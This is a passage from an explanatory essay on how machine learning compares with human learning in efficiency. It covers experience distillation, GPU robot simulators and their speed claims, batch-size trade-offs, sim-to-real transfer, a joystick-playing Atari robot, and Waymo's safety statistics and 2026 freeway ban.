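The researchers tested this on 749 software tasks and six text adventure games. The software scores measure how often the model succeeded on a single attempt, and the game scores are averages on a common scale.

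| Model | Software tasks | Text games |
|---|---|---|
| Before any practice | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| With its record in the input | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| After experience distillation, without the record | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| After training directly on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |

Reinforcement learning used 9.6 times as many attempts on the software tasks and 57.2 times as many in the games, and still did worse. If the same reductions applied to the training that Patel describes, 500 attempts at an exercise would fall to about 52 using the software ratio, or about nine using the games ratio. A student's one or two attempts would then seem much less exceptional.

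The student also learned more when Gou and colleagues had the teacher produce more material from the same attempts at the software tasks, so computation clearly replaced some experience here. However, 16 times as much material only about doubled the share of the record's benefit that the student kept, from 32% to 65%.

The researchers also tried imagined practice, in which a model predicted how the game would respond to the teacher's decisions. In a game called Detective, imagined rollouts of up to 100 decisions preserved only 19% of the benefit. Rollouts of two decisions preserved 68%, and a single decision with no predicted response preserved 87%. Small prediction errors probably built up over the longer rollouts. In one of the five games in this test, two decisions worked better than one, but on average the model learned more without imagined responses.

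The most serious limitation is that the main results come from tasks the student model had already practised. For the software tasks, the record included a successful repair, so the model may have partly memorised solutions. Its success rate rose from 5.3% to 51.4% on familiar tasks, but only from 4.6% to 8.8% on 494 new software tasks. A person who had repaired 749 programs would probably carry over more of what she had learned.

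### Whether companies had reason to save data

Knoche argues that language models use data wastefully partly because companies have had little reason to do otherwise. Internet text was plentiful, so training on new text usually made more sense than using extra computation on old text. On this account, some of the gap between people and machines comes from the price of data and computation rather than from limits on what machines can do.

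The results from Kim and colleagues support this. If the best weight decay for scarce data is 30 times the usual value, developers can't have been optimising their standard settings for scarce data. Methods as old as averaging several models also cut the data needed to a fifth, which suggests that researchers hadn't looked very hard for ways to use less of it.

The argument is less convincing where data has always been expensive, as with teleoperation and expert examples. Companies that pay for such data would benefit from needing less, yet they still buy a great deal of it. The BabyLM entrants also tried to learn more from a fixed amount of text, with limited success outside grammar. But most of them had much less computation than a large company, so their results don't show what such a company could achieve if it tried to do the same.

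Companies that rely on web text will soon have more reason to try using computation in place of new text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. At those rates, after five years there would be about 1,000 times as much computation but only 16% more text. Training a compute-optimal model would take roughly 32 times as much text as before. Using the extra computation for larger models, repeated passes and generated documents would therefore make more sense than it does now. For software exercises that a computer can check in seconds, though, it may still be cheaper to run another thousand attempts than to learn more from each one.

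## What a simulated year of practice is worth

Developers can use a physics simulator to repeat physical tasks many times, as they can with software exercises. The simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move, so it can run thousands of attempts at once. Developers often report the results in simulated years. But a simulated year can take from about five minutes to almost three years to compute on one graphics card, depending on the simulator and the scene. Readers also can't tell much from the number of years about how well the robot will work outside the simulator.

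### Thousands of robots on one chip

A simulator advances time in small steps, often a hundredth of a second or less. At each step it works out which parts are touching, calculates the forces on them, and moves everything slightly. The policy then receives the robot's new state and chooses the next action.

Older systems calculated the physics and rewards on ordinary processors and ran the policy on a graphics chip. In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) point out that a 64-core processor can run only about 128 copies of a task in the simplest arrangement, and that copying data between the two kinds of chip slows the system down. OpenAI needed 30 hours to teach a simulated hand to turn a block, using 384 machines with 6,144 cores in total, plus eight graphics chips.

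Isaac Gym, a simulator from NVIDIA, runs both the simulation and the policy on the graphics chip. The chip can do the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once, so it can update thousands of joints together. The simulator puts every robot into one large scene but keeps the robots from affecting one another. It stores their positions and speeds in long tables that the policy can read directly, so little data has to leave the chip. Makoviychuk and colleagues matched one of OpenAI's results, 20 successful turns in a row, after about an hour on a single graphics card.

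All the copies use the same policy. For each step a copy records, the learning algorithm calculates how to change the policy's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. It then averages these changes over many steps from all the copies and applies the average to the shared policy.

If one robot slips on a slope and another crosses it with shorter strides, both will be a little more likely to take short strides on slopes after the update. The time steps that go into an update are called a batch. Rudin and colleagues used 24 time steps from each of 4,096 robots, for a batch of 98,304.

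### What the speed claims measure

The largest published claims for simulators differ by a factor of hundreds. NVIDIA's *Reinforcing the Value of Simulation by Teaching Dexterity to a Real Robot* describes DeXtreme, a project that taught a four-fingered robot hand to turn a cube to a requested position. Training took 32 hours on one server and produced the equivalent of 42 years of one robot's experience. NVIDIA also reports that Isaac Lab, a successor to Isaac Gym, simulates 27 minutes of a humanoid robot's experience per second.

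In December 2024, university and company researchers announced an even faster simulator, Genesis. Jim Fan, an NVIDIA researcher who had a minor part in the project, wrote that an hour of computing gives a robot 10 years of experience, according to OODA Loop's *New physics sim trains robots 430,000 times faster than reality*.

| System | Published claim | Speed-up factor | Simulated time per hour |
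|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab, humanoid on rough ground | 27 minutes per second | 1,620 | 67 days |
| DeXtreme, hand turning a cube | 42 years in 32 hours | about 11,500 | 1.3 years |
| Genesis, according to Fan | 10 years per hour | 87,600 | 10 years |
| Genesis, headline claim | 430,000 times real speed | 430,000 | 49 years |

Fan's figure is only about a fifth of the headline claim for the same simulator, but he was making an informal comparison with the film *The Matrix*, so the difference may mean little. A more serious problem is that the headline figure is for simple simulations, as The Decoder's *Genesis speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430000x faster than reality* notes. The simulator ran at 43 million frames a second, and each frame covers a hundredth of a second, which gives 430,000 seconds of simulated time per second. The developers later explained that they had measured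 this rate on a robot arm in a static setting. The DeXtreme figure, by contrast, covers a complete training run and produced a policy that worked on a physical hand.

A critic claimed in a blog post that Genesis was 150 times slower than advertised, which would mean it ran at about 2,900 times real time. Its developers disputed this and published further tests, including some in which robot arms moved at random and grippers shook the objects they held.

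An independent comparison suggests that figures this far apart can both be right for different scenes. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simulators on the same consumer graphics card, with the same time step of a hundredth of a second. It used one scene of a robot arm moving towards random positions and another of a stack of 27 cubes falling to the ground. The table converts its results to speed-up factors, each measured with the most copies the simulator could run.

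| Simulator | Robot arm | Falling cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 111,000 | 223 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 35,400 | 1,660 |
| MJX | 19,100 | 53 |
| Isaac Lab | 18,500 | 4,720 |
| ManiSkill | 1,490 | 737 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 1,350 | 0.35 |
| Madrona | not supported | 4,810 |

Genesis was by far the fastest simulator with the arm, but it ran almost 500 times slower with the cubes. MuJoCo Playground ran 256 stacks of cubes at once, and together they produced less than a second of simulated time per real second. The cubes are slow to simulate mainly because they touch. When one cube presses on another, the force passes to its neighbours, so the simulator has to solve for many contacts together. A drawer full of cutlery is more like the cubes than like an arm moving through empty air, because the pieces touch each other.

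These tests also leave out camera images, the policy and the learning updates, all of which take time in a real training run. Genesis AI, a company that the Genesis developers founded, has published a figure that includes the images and the policy. *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026) reports that one full test of a robot model takes more than 200 hours on a physical robot and less than half an hour in the simulator. That is a speed-up of more than 400 times, about a thousandth of the headline claim. The company doesn't say how many graphics chips it used.

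### Why more copies help less and less

Each recorded step provides an estimate of how to change the policy's parameters, but the estimate is noisy. A robot may have stayed upright because it placed its foot well or because the ground happened to be flat. Averaging over many steps cancels much of this noise, so an average of a hundred steps is much more reliable than an average of ten. But once an average is nearly right, adding ten times as many steps hardly changes it.

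McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, express this as a trade-off between the number of updates and the amount of experience:

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates needed to reach a chosen level of performance, and E is the number of examples needed, which here means simulated steps. Smin is the fewest updates that could be enough with enormous batches, and Emin is the fewest examples that could be enough with tiny ones. The critical batch size is Emin divided by Smin. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples.

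Since E equals the batch size B multiplied by S, the formula can also be written as two separate ones:

S = Smin × (1 + critical size/B)

E = Emin × (1 + B/critical size)

Suppose that a walking robot needs at least 1,000 updates and at least 10 million steps. The critical batch size is then 10,000. If each copy supplies 25 steps per update and a simulated second has 50 steps, the same skill can take very different amounts of experience:

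| Copies | Batch size | Updates | Total steps | Simulated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 11 million | 61 hours |
| 400 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 million | 111 hours |
| 4,000 | 100,000 | 1,100 | 110 million | 611 hours |
| 40,000 | 1 million | 1,010 | 1.01 billion | 5,611 hours |

If every update takes one second, going from 40 copies to 400 cuts the run time from about three hours to 33 minutes. Going to 4,000 cuts it to 18 minutes, but going to 40,000 saves only another 90 seconds. The robots walk equally well in each case, yet a team with 40,000 copies could report nearly eight months of practice and a team with 40 copies only two and a half days.

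In practice, an update usually takes longer as the batch grows, so the largest batches may save no time. Developers with many chips can still have good reason to use large batches, because simulated steps cost little and engineers want results sooner.

McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from about 20, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million, for the five-player version of Dota 2. The critical size tends to be larger for harder tasks, in which one example is less help in deciding what to do in the next. It also typically grows by a factor of ten or more during training, because the remaining improvements are small compared with the noise. A batch that is wastefully large early in training may therefore be about right later.

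This fits the OpenAI Five team's finding that eight times as much experience per update made early learning only 2.5 times as fast. By the formula, their smaller batch was a little under half the critical size at that stage, and the larger one was nearly four times that size.

The formula is an approximation. Its derivation assumes that developers always choose the best size for each change to the parameters, which they can't do exactly. The formula matched the results for seven Atari games fairly well, but some games departed from it when batches were very small. McCandlish and colleagues could not do the full set of runs for five-player Dota 2, so they give only a lower limit for that game.

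### Many short lives and one long one

The formula counts steps but leaves out how they affect one another. A robot may stumble because it put a foot in the wrong place half a second earlier. The algorithm can learn this from a recorded stretch of walking only if the recording includes both the misplaced foot and the stumble.

Rudin and colleagues tested how short these stretches can be by changing the number of robots while keeping the batch size fixed. In a batch of 98,304 steps, each of 128 robots contributes 768 steps, or about 15 seconds of walking. With 16,384 robots, each contributes six steps, or about an eighth of a second. More robots made training faster, but above a certain number the policy became much worse. Learning became difficult when each robot supplied less than about half a second of walking per batch.

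Using very few robots also made the policy somewhat worse. Rudin and colleagues think this is because a robot's position hardly changes from one step to the next, so a long recording of one robot contains many near-duplicates. Thousands of robots on different slopes and stairs provide more variety. For a given run time, an intermediate number of robots gave the best results.

The algorithm can partly make up for short stretches by using a second network, called a critic, to estimate what rewards will follow. But the critic also learns from the simulated robots, so if no attempt lasts longer than 20 seconds, as in this project, neither network can learn about anything that takes a minute to develop. For example, a motor that gradually overheats would never cause a problem in training, even after 800 hours of simulated walking.

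DeXtreme has the same limitation on a larger scale. It ran more than 100,000 copies at once, so its 42 years come to less than four hours per copy. The physical hand needed to cool down after 10 to 15 trials, and NVIDIA's researchers often had to tighten its screws or replace its cables. A person who had used one hand for 42 years would know a good deal about how it ages, but the policy couldn't learn this because the simulated hands didn't wear out.

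Practice also has to come in a useful order. Rudin's robots started on steps 5 centimetres high and moved to harder terrain, with steps up to 20 centimetres, once they had crossed the easier terrain. After 500 policy updates, the robots could walk down stairs but still had trouble climbing them. By 1,000 updates, they had reached the hardest level of every type of terrain.

Extra copies can't replace this progression. A million simulated beginners who each practise for one second accumulate 278 hours of experience, but none of them can try the stairs with the skill they will gain from the next update.

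### Preparing for a world nobody has measured

A policy usually performs worse on a physical robot than in the simulator where it was trained, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. The gap arises partly because simulators have to simplify the physics, and partly because developers don't know the exact friction of a floor or strength of a motor.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far simulated objects can stray from real ones. They rolled a steel ball down a wooden slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide, and recorded where the cubes were five seconds later. They did this 16 times, then repeated it in several simulators, using the sizes, weights and friction they had measured. They matched simulated cubes to real ones as closely as possible, and the average distance between them was 2.5 centimetres in ManiSkill, 4.8 in Genesis and 5.4 in Isaac Lab. In Madrona, the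 cubes kept sliding and ended up more than two metres away.

Even ManiSkill, the closest match, had an average error greater than the width of a cube, and it was among the slower simulators in the speed tests. The fastest simulator therefore isn't necessarily the most accurate, though ManiSkill's lead in accuracy may not extend to other objects, since the test covered only one kind of collision.

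When the simulators ran identical copies of the collision, every copy in Genesis and MJX ended in exactly the same way. In Isaac Lab, the cubes' final positions differed by an average of 4.2 centimetres between copies, because the chip can add numbers in a different order and the tiny rounding errors grow with each contact. These accidental differences don't represent the differences between real floors or real robots, so developers who want useful variety have to add it deliberately.

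The usual method is domain randomisation. Developers give each copy a different value for every physical property, chosen from a plausible range, instead of trying to find the exact value. Rudin's robots walked on ground with friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.25, and the simulator gave each one a random push every ten seconds. It also added noise to their sensor readings, based on measurements from the physical robot. A policy that can walk under all these conditions has a good chance of walking on a floor that nobody has measured, if the floor's properties fall within the simulated range.

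Varying the friction of the simulated floor makes some of the practice inefficient by design. If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8, much of the training will have taken place on floors that are more or less slippery. Very wide friction ranges can also produce a cautious policy that takes small steps everywhere because some of its practice floors were as slippery as ice.

### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

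Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI took randomisation much further in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They trained a policy entirely in simulation, then used it to solve a Rubik's Cube with a physical five-fingered hand.

An existing program calculated the sequence of moves to solve the puzzle, and the policy controlled the fingers. The policy needed only two operations: turning the top face by 90 degrees and flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The team broke every move down into these two operations because the hand could turn the top face much more easily than the others.

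Choosing the randomisation ranges manually is difficult. If they are too narrow, the physical hand may fall outside them, and if they are too wide from the start, the policy may not learn anything. Akkaya and colleagues started with easy conditions and had the program widen the ranges automatically as the policy improved.

The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt while handling the cube. If a finger moved less than expected, for example, the policy could adjust its next movements accordingly. The researchers found clear signs that it was learning in this way, although its parameters were fixed. As with AdA, practice in many slightly different worlds had trained it to identify the one it was in.

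Training in simulation still required a lot of work on the physical hand. When the researchers sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, the joints moved differently. They added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger except the thumb, then adjusted the model to match recordings of the real hand more closely. These changes substantially improved performance. They also rebuilt parts of the real hand, extended the rubber on its fingertips and made its tendons last several times longer.

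Modelling the cube took similar care, because a real cube has 26 visible pieces that press against one another and bends slightly. If one face is a little out of line, a neighbouring face may still turn and push it into place, but if it is too far out, the neighbour locks. A simulator that left this out would let a policy practise moves that jam a real cube.

DeXtreme later achieved the simpler task of turning a solid cube, using a cheaper hand and ordinary cameras. A loose connection made the thumb slightly faulty during most of the physical tests, but the policies still worked reliably. NVIDIA attributes this to the unusual combinations of conditions used in training. Nobody had simulated that fault on purpose, so the result is better evidence for randomisation than a test with a perfect hand would have been.

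### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Walking robots mostly touch the ground, which usually stays still and which a developer can describe fairly well by its height and friction. A hand touches an object in several places at once, and the object moves in response. Small differences in force at each fingertip can affect whether it turns or slips. Objects may also bend, spill or come apart.

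Small errors also matter more for hands than for legs. A walking robot that puts its foot down a centimetre off target can correct its balance on the next step, but a gripper that is off by the same amount may miss a pen, and a hand that drops a cube can't pick it up from the floor.

Walking also requires less information about the outside world. A robot's sensors can measure its joints and tilt directly, though many walking robots also map the ground ahead. A robot hand must track an object that its own fingers partly hide. DeXtreme needed a separate network for this, trained on about 5 million artificial images with varied lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. OpenAI's system used three cameras to find the cube and a motion-capture system to locate the fingertips.

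Hands are harder to train than legs, even in simulation. On the same model of graphics card, Makoviychuk and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in under two minutes but took 35 minutes to train a simulated hand to turn a cube.

Genesis AI's use of its own simulator reflects this difference. The company says simulated practice has produced strong results in controlling humanoid robots. But it has so far trained its general robot models, which mainly handle objects, on real data and used simulation only for testing. It found that simulated training data still needed a lot of work to match what robots encounter in use, while real data was affordable enough for the time being.

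The company compared three models on 14 tasks, with 200 attempts at each, and found a correlation of 0.90 between their results in simulation and on physical robots. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.93. These are the company's own figures. A simulator can rank policies correctly without being accurate enough to train one, because a policy in training will exploit any error that earns it a reward, such as a simulated glass that never slips. A policy trained only on real data has had no opportunity to learn to exploit these errors.

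### Atari with a real joystick

Atari games let researchers study physical learning without the difficulties of handling cloth or cutlery. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays the games with an ordinary joystick. One motor moves the stick up and down, another left and right, and a third presses the button. A camera films the game on a small screen, which also displays coded patterns that signal to the program when it has scored. The parts cost less than $1,000.

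The game runs at 60 frames a second and, unlike in the usual Atari tests, doesn't pause while the agent chooses an action. The joystick moves about 165 milliseconds after a change on the screen, not counting the time a neural network takes to choose an action. This delay, which is similar to a person's reaction time, comes from displaying the picture, capturing and processing it, and moving the stick. The agent acts 30 times a second, so it makes about five more decisions before one takes effect. In Pong, it has to start moving the paddle well before the ball arrives.

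Learning also takes time, which could cause further delay. The program therefore sends each action as soon as it chooses it, then updates its parameters before it processes the next picture. It stores its experience and learns from a mixture of old and very recent steps.

The agents practised six games for five and a half hours each, and Javed and colleagues repeated each game at least four times. The agents improved on every game, with similar results across runs. The experiment took about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. Javed and colleagues report average reward over time instead of human-normalised scores, so the results don't show how the agents compare with people or with programs on the Atari 100k benchmark.

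The robot needed several rounds of repair before it could run this long without a breakdown. In early versions, screws came loose, plastic gears wore down, and the robot's jerky movements wore out the joystick. The team switched to metal gears, smoothed the movements, and added a reflex that briefly turns off a motor when it draws too much current. Simulation needs none of these fixes, which is one reason simulated practice is so much cheaper.

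Javed and colleagues trained each policy on one robot for six hours, then tested it on that robot and on a second one built to the same design. The most important result was that the policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, especially in those that required precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

Javed and colleagues conclude that if two nearly identical machines can differ enough to spoil a policy, a simulator and a real robot may differ even more. The experiment doesn't test this directly. Each policy had practised on only one machine, so its training didn't prepare it for others. Randomised training is meant to prevent this kind of failure, and DeXtreme's policies, which were trained that way, coped with a faulty thumb.

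In Pong and Kangaroo, the team also let agents continue learning after the change of robot, and their performance recovered with practice. There were only two or three runs per game, but the results suggest that developers could also let a policy adjust to the robot it has instead of preparing it for every possible robot. Most robots can't do this today, because their parameters stay fixed once they are in use.

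### Twenty minutes of walking without a simulator

Some robots have learned to walk entirely through physical practice. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur this way. Because repeated failures can damage a robot, they developed a method that needed a modest number of trials and little adjustment for each task. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) reported that a robot had learned to walk in 20 minutes.

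Rudin's robot trained for about as long as the robot that learned directly, but its 819 hours of simulated walking gave it about 2,500 times as much experience. It also had to learn to climb stairs and cross obstacles, so a fairer comparison is with Rudin's policy for flat ground, which trained in under four minutes. If that run simulated walking at the same rate, it produced up to 164 hours of experience, almost 500 times as much as the robot that learned directly had.

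The simulated and physical robots learned by different methods, so the 500-fold difference in experience does not show that simulated walking is 500 times less informative than real walking. Rudin's algorithm collects a new batch of experience for each update and then discards it, which makes sense when another batch takes less than a second. A program that learns on a physical robot has good reason to store its experience and learn from it repeatedly, as the Atari agents do. The simulated robots also practised under many conditions so that the policy would work on a machine it had never controlled, while the physical robot had to learn about only its own body.

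Simulated years of walking therefore measure how much practice a particular method used when practice was easy to get, not how much experience walking requires. The 819 hours don't show that machines are slow to learn to walk. Nor do the 20 minutes of physical practice show that machines learn as well as animals do, because engineers chose the reward and much of the set-up in advance.

For other tasks, direct practice may be impractical however efficient the learning method is. A small robot can fall over for 20 minutes without much harm, but it would be too dangerous to let a car learn to brake through collisions. A robotic hand that must pause after every 15 trials would take a very long time to complete even a few thousand. In such cases, a simulated year can be valuable even if most of it is repetitive, as long as the simulator reproduces the contacts and delays that matter for the task.

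Javed and colleagues suggest an experiment that would give a more useful estimate of this. Policies could practise Atari games in simulation for hundreds of millions of frames and then play on the physical robot. Researchers could compare their scores with those of policies that had learned on the robot for a few hours. A hundred million frames is about 463 hours of play. If a policy with that much simulated practice scored the same on the robot as one with five hours of physical practice, an hour of simulated practice would be worth about 39 seconds of physical practice for that game, method and robot.

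## From a trained system to everyday use

A chess program can play people as soon as its training ends, because those games follow the same rules as its practice games. After a driving program is trained, its developers, and usually a regulator, still need evidence that it will be safe in traffic situations it has not encountered. Gathering that evidence can take much longer than training, and evidence from city streets may not apply to freeways.

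### Waymo from 2009 to 2026

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, states that the project's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Waymo now reports more than 4 million miles a week, so its fleet covers 1.3 million miles in about two days.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eleven years after the project began. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that they could reach a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. The 2026 figure was about half that, at more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

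| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project |
| 2015 | About 1.3 million autonomous test miles so far |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix |
| May 2023 | 10,000 rides a week |
| May 2024 | 50,000 rides a week |
| April 2025 | 250,000 rides a week |
| November 2025 | Freeway rides begin in California |
| 2026 | More than 500,000 rides a week |
| November 2026 | Freeway rides stop in every market |

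Waymo can copy its software to a new car in minutes, but someone still has to build the car, fit its sensors and find somewhere to charge it. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo also sends cars with human drivers to map the streets and run tests before it launches in a new city, and that it plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

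### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

People rarely kill anyone when they drive. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a test fleet could drive for years without a death and still be more dangerous than people. Kalra and Paddock calculate how far it would have to go:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

Here n is the number of miles without a death, F is the human death rate per mile, and C is the level of confidence. For 95% confidence,

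n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over about 275 million miles. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a one-in-twenty chance of covering that distance without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Testers who want to show more than the minimum must drive much farther. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures, all for 95% confidence.

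| What testers want to establish | Using deaths | Using reported injuries | Using reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than people, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is similar to people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is better than people, if its true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

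The last row allows for bad luck, so a car that really is 20% safer would pass four times out of five. At Waymo's present rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, driving 11 billion miles would take 55 years.

A self-driving car that is much safer than human drivers can be shown to be safer in less time. If such cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths. Waymo's fleet could drive that far in about three years.

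Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and has probably passed 275 million since then. But the simple test requires that nobody died during those miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it hasn't driven enough miles in the areas where it operates for a statistically significant one.

Waymo also keeps updating the software that drives its fleet. It pools the results from all versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes to compare. If a company with Waymo's mileage changed its software every two months, each version would cover about 33 million miles. That is plenty for comparing injuries, but only an eighth of the minimum needed to compare deaths.

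The 275 million figure may be too strict in one respect. The national death rate is total deaths divided by the miles driven by all vehicles, so the deaths in a two-car collision count once. A company counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars but divides only by its own miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo therefore compares its cars with the rate for crashed vehicles.

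A driving test would be much quicker, but according to RAND testimony, it can demonstrate only basic skills. An examiner who watches a teenager stop at red lights can reasonably assume that she would also stop for a fallen tree, because the examiner knows a lot about people. The examiner has no such basis for guessing how a program will behave outside the test.

### What less serious crashes can show

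Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet collects evidence about them much faster. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. By its figures, Waymo had about 180 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, Waymo had roughly three, and human drivers would have had roughly 58.

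Independent researchers have found similar reductions with less data. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. ConsumerAffairs (2026) adds that they had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles. The study is based on only 64 driverless crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), and its researchers say current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

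The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis make today's roads safer, but a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

Empty cars might also make the results look better than they should, because nobody inside can get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. Waymo has a good answer to most of this objection, which is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%.

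Inferring deaths from injuries is harder, because driverless cars don't have the same mixture of mild and serious crashes as people. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of people's. Since they tend to be less deadly than collisions at intersections, deaths may have fallen even more than injuries. But a program could also have a rare fault that kills several people at once, and millions of miles of ordinary driving might not reveal it.

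### Evidence from simulated driving

A simulator can repeat a dangerous situation as often as engineers like. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million real miles without a driver, and the company said its software had also driven billions of miles in simulation (Waymo, 2026). Two billion simulated miles would be about ten for every real one.

Waymo announced a new world model at the same time. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to generate its cars' laser sensor readings as well as camera images. Engineers can start from a recorded drive and change the weather, the road layout or what other drivers do. The model then generates what the car's sensors would detect as the software drives through the altered scene.

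Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded street work poorly when the simulated car takes a very different route, because the recording has gaps. The new model can fill these gaps using what it has learned elsewhere. It can also generate situations Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Long scenes are harder because they take more computation and the picture tends to deteriorate, but Waymo says a more efficient version of the model can simulate them and stay realistic.

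To turn such tests into a safety estimate, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs on real roads. For example, if a child runs out from behind a van once every 10 million miles and the software fails to stop in 1% of simulated trials, this situation adds one crash per billion miles. The fleet would encounter it only about 20 times a year, too few to measure a 1% failure rate, but a simulator can run it a million times.

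Engineers can add up the simulation results for every situation they know about, but the total leaves out situations nobody has thought of. It is also wrong if simulated children move less erratically than real ones. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road testing with methods such as simulation, trials of particular scenarios and limited public pilots, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

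Waymo researchers have also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had created the danger, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software doesn't make the mistakes that kill people now, but researchers can't find new kinds of mistakes by replaying old crashes.

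### Roadworks

Waymo's trouble with freeways in 2026 illustrates the difference. Its safety comparison covers only ordinary streets because it has driven relatively few miles on freeways. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company began freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, and resumed them in July. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars during the pause.

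In early November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides everywhere, though it continued testing with specialists at the wheel. *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Waymo also recalled about 4,500 cars, after 11 had entered closed freeway lanes since the start of October.

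Waymo said the November construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its injury rate. But regulators can act before anyone is hurt, and the state treated the incidents as an imminent danger to road workers.

Construction zones are hard for a car that relies partly on a map made in advance, because workers move cones, put up temporary barriers and direct traffic by hand. Roadworks are foreseeable, and Waymo had known about this weakness for about six months. The company could simulate a closed lane as many times as it liked, but its corrections still didn't work reliably on the road.

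California's ban on Waymo robotaxis on freeways will last until the company shows that its corrections work. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state wants evidence that the cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. An engineer may write a fix in a week, but each round of correction, testing and review takes months.

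### What fits in a car

A driving policy also has to run on a computer inside the car, because a car at 65 miles an hour travels 29 metres a second and can't depend on a connection to a data centre that may drop in a tunnel. That computer has to work within limits on power, heat and cost.

One of the tightest limits is how fast the computer can read its memory. In a simple network, every decision uses every parameter. Suppose a car's computer reads 200 gigabytes a second and the policy has to make ten decisions a second. The computer can read 20 gigabytes per decision, enough for 20 billion parameters of one byte each. The 5-trillion-parameter model that Patel has in mind would be 250 times too large. If the car had to decide twice as often, the largest possible policy would be half the size.

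Knoche cited this kind of limit when he imagined an enlarged EfficientZero V2 learning to drive. Developers can ease it by designing networks that use only some of their parameters for each decision, or by training a large model in a data centre and then training a small one to imitate it. But the small model may lose some of the large one's skill in rare situations, where a driver most needs it.

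Waymo's cars can request help from a person when their software can't interpret a scene. This works well for a car waiting beside a blocked street, but it is less useful on a freeway, where a car at full speed travels 145 metres during a five-second wait for an answer.

Hardware also weakens the advantage of copying. A company can send new parameters to thousands of cars overnight, but if the new policy needs a more powerful computer, mechanics may have to replace the one in every car.

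### Software that spreads at once

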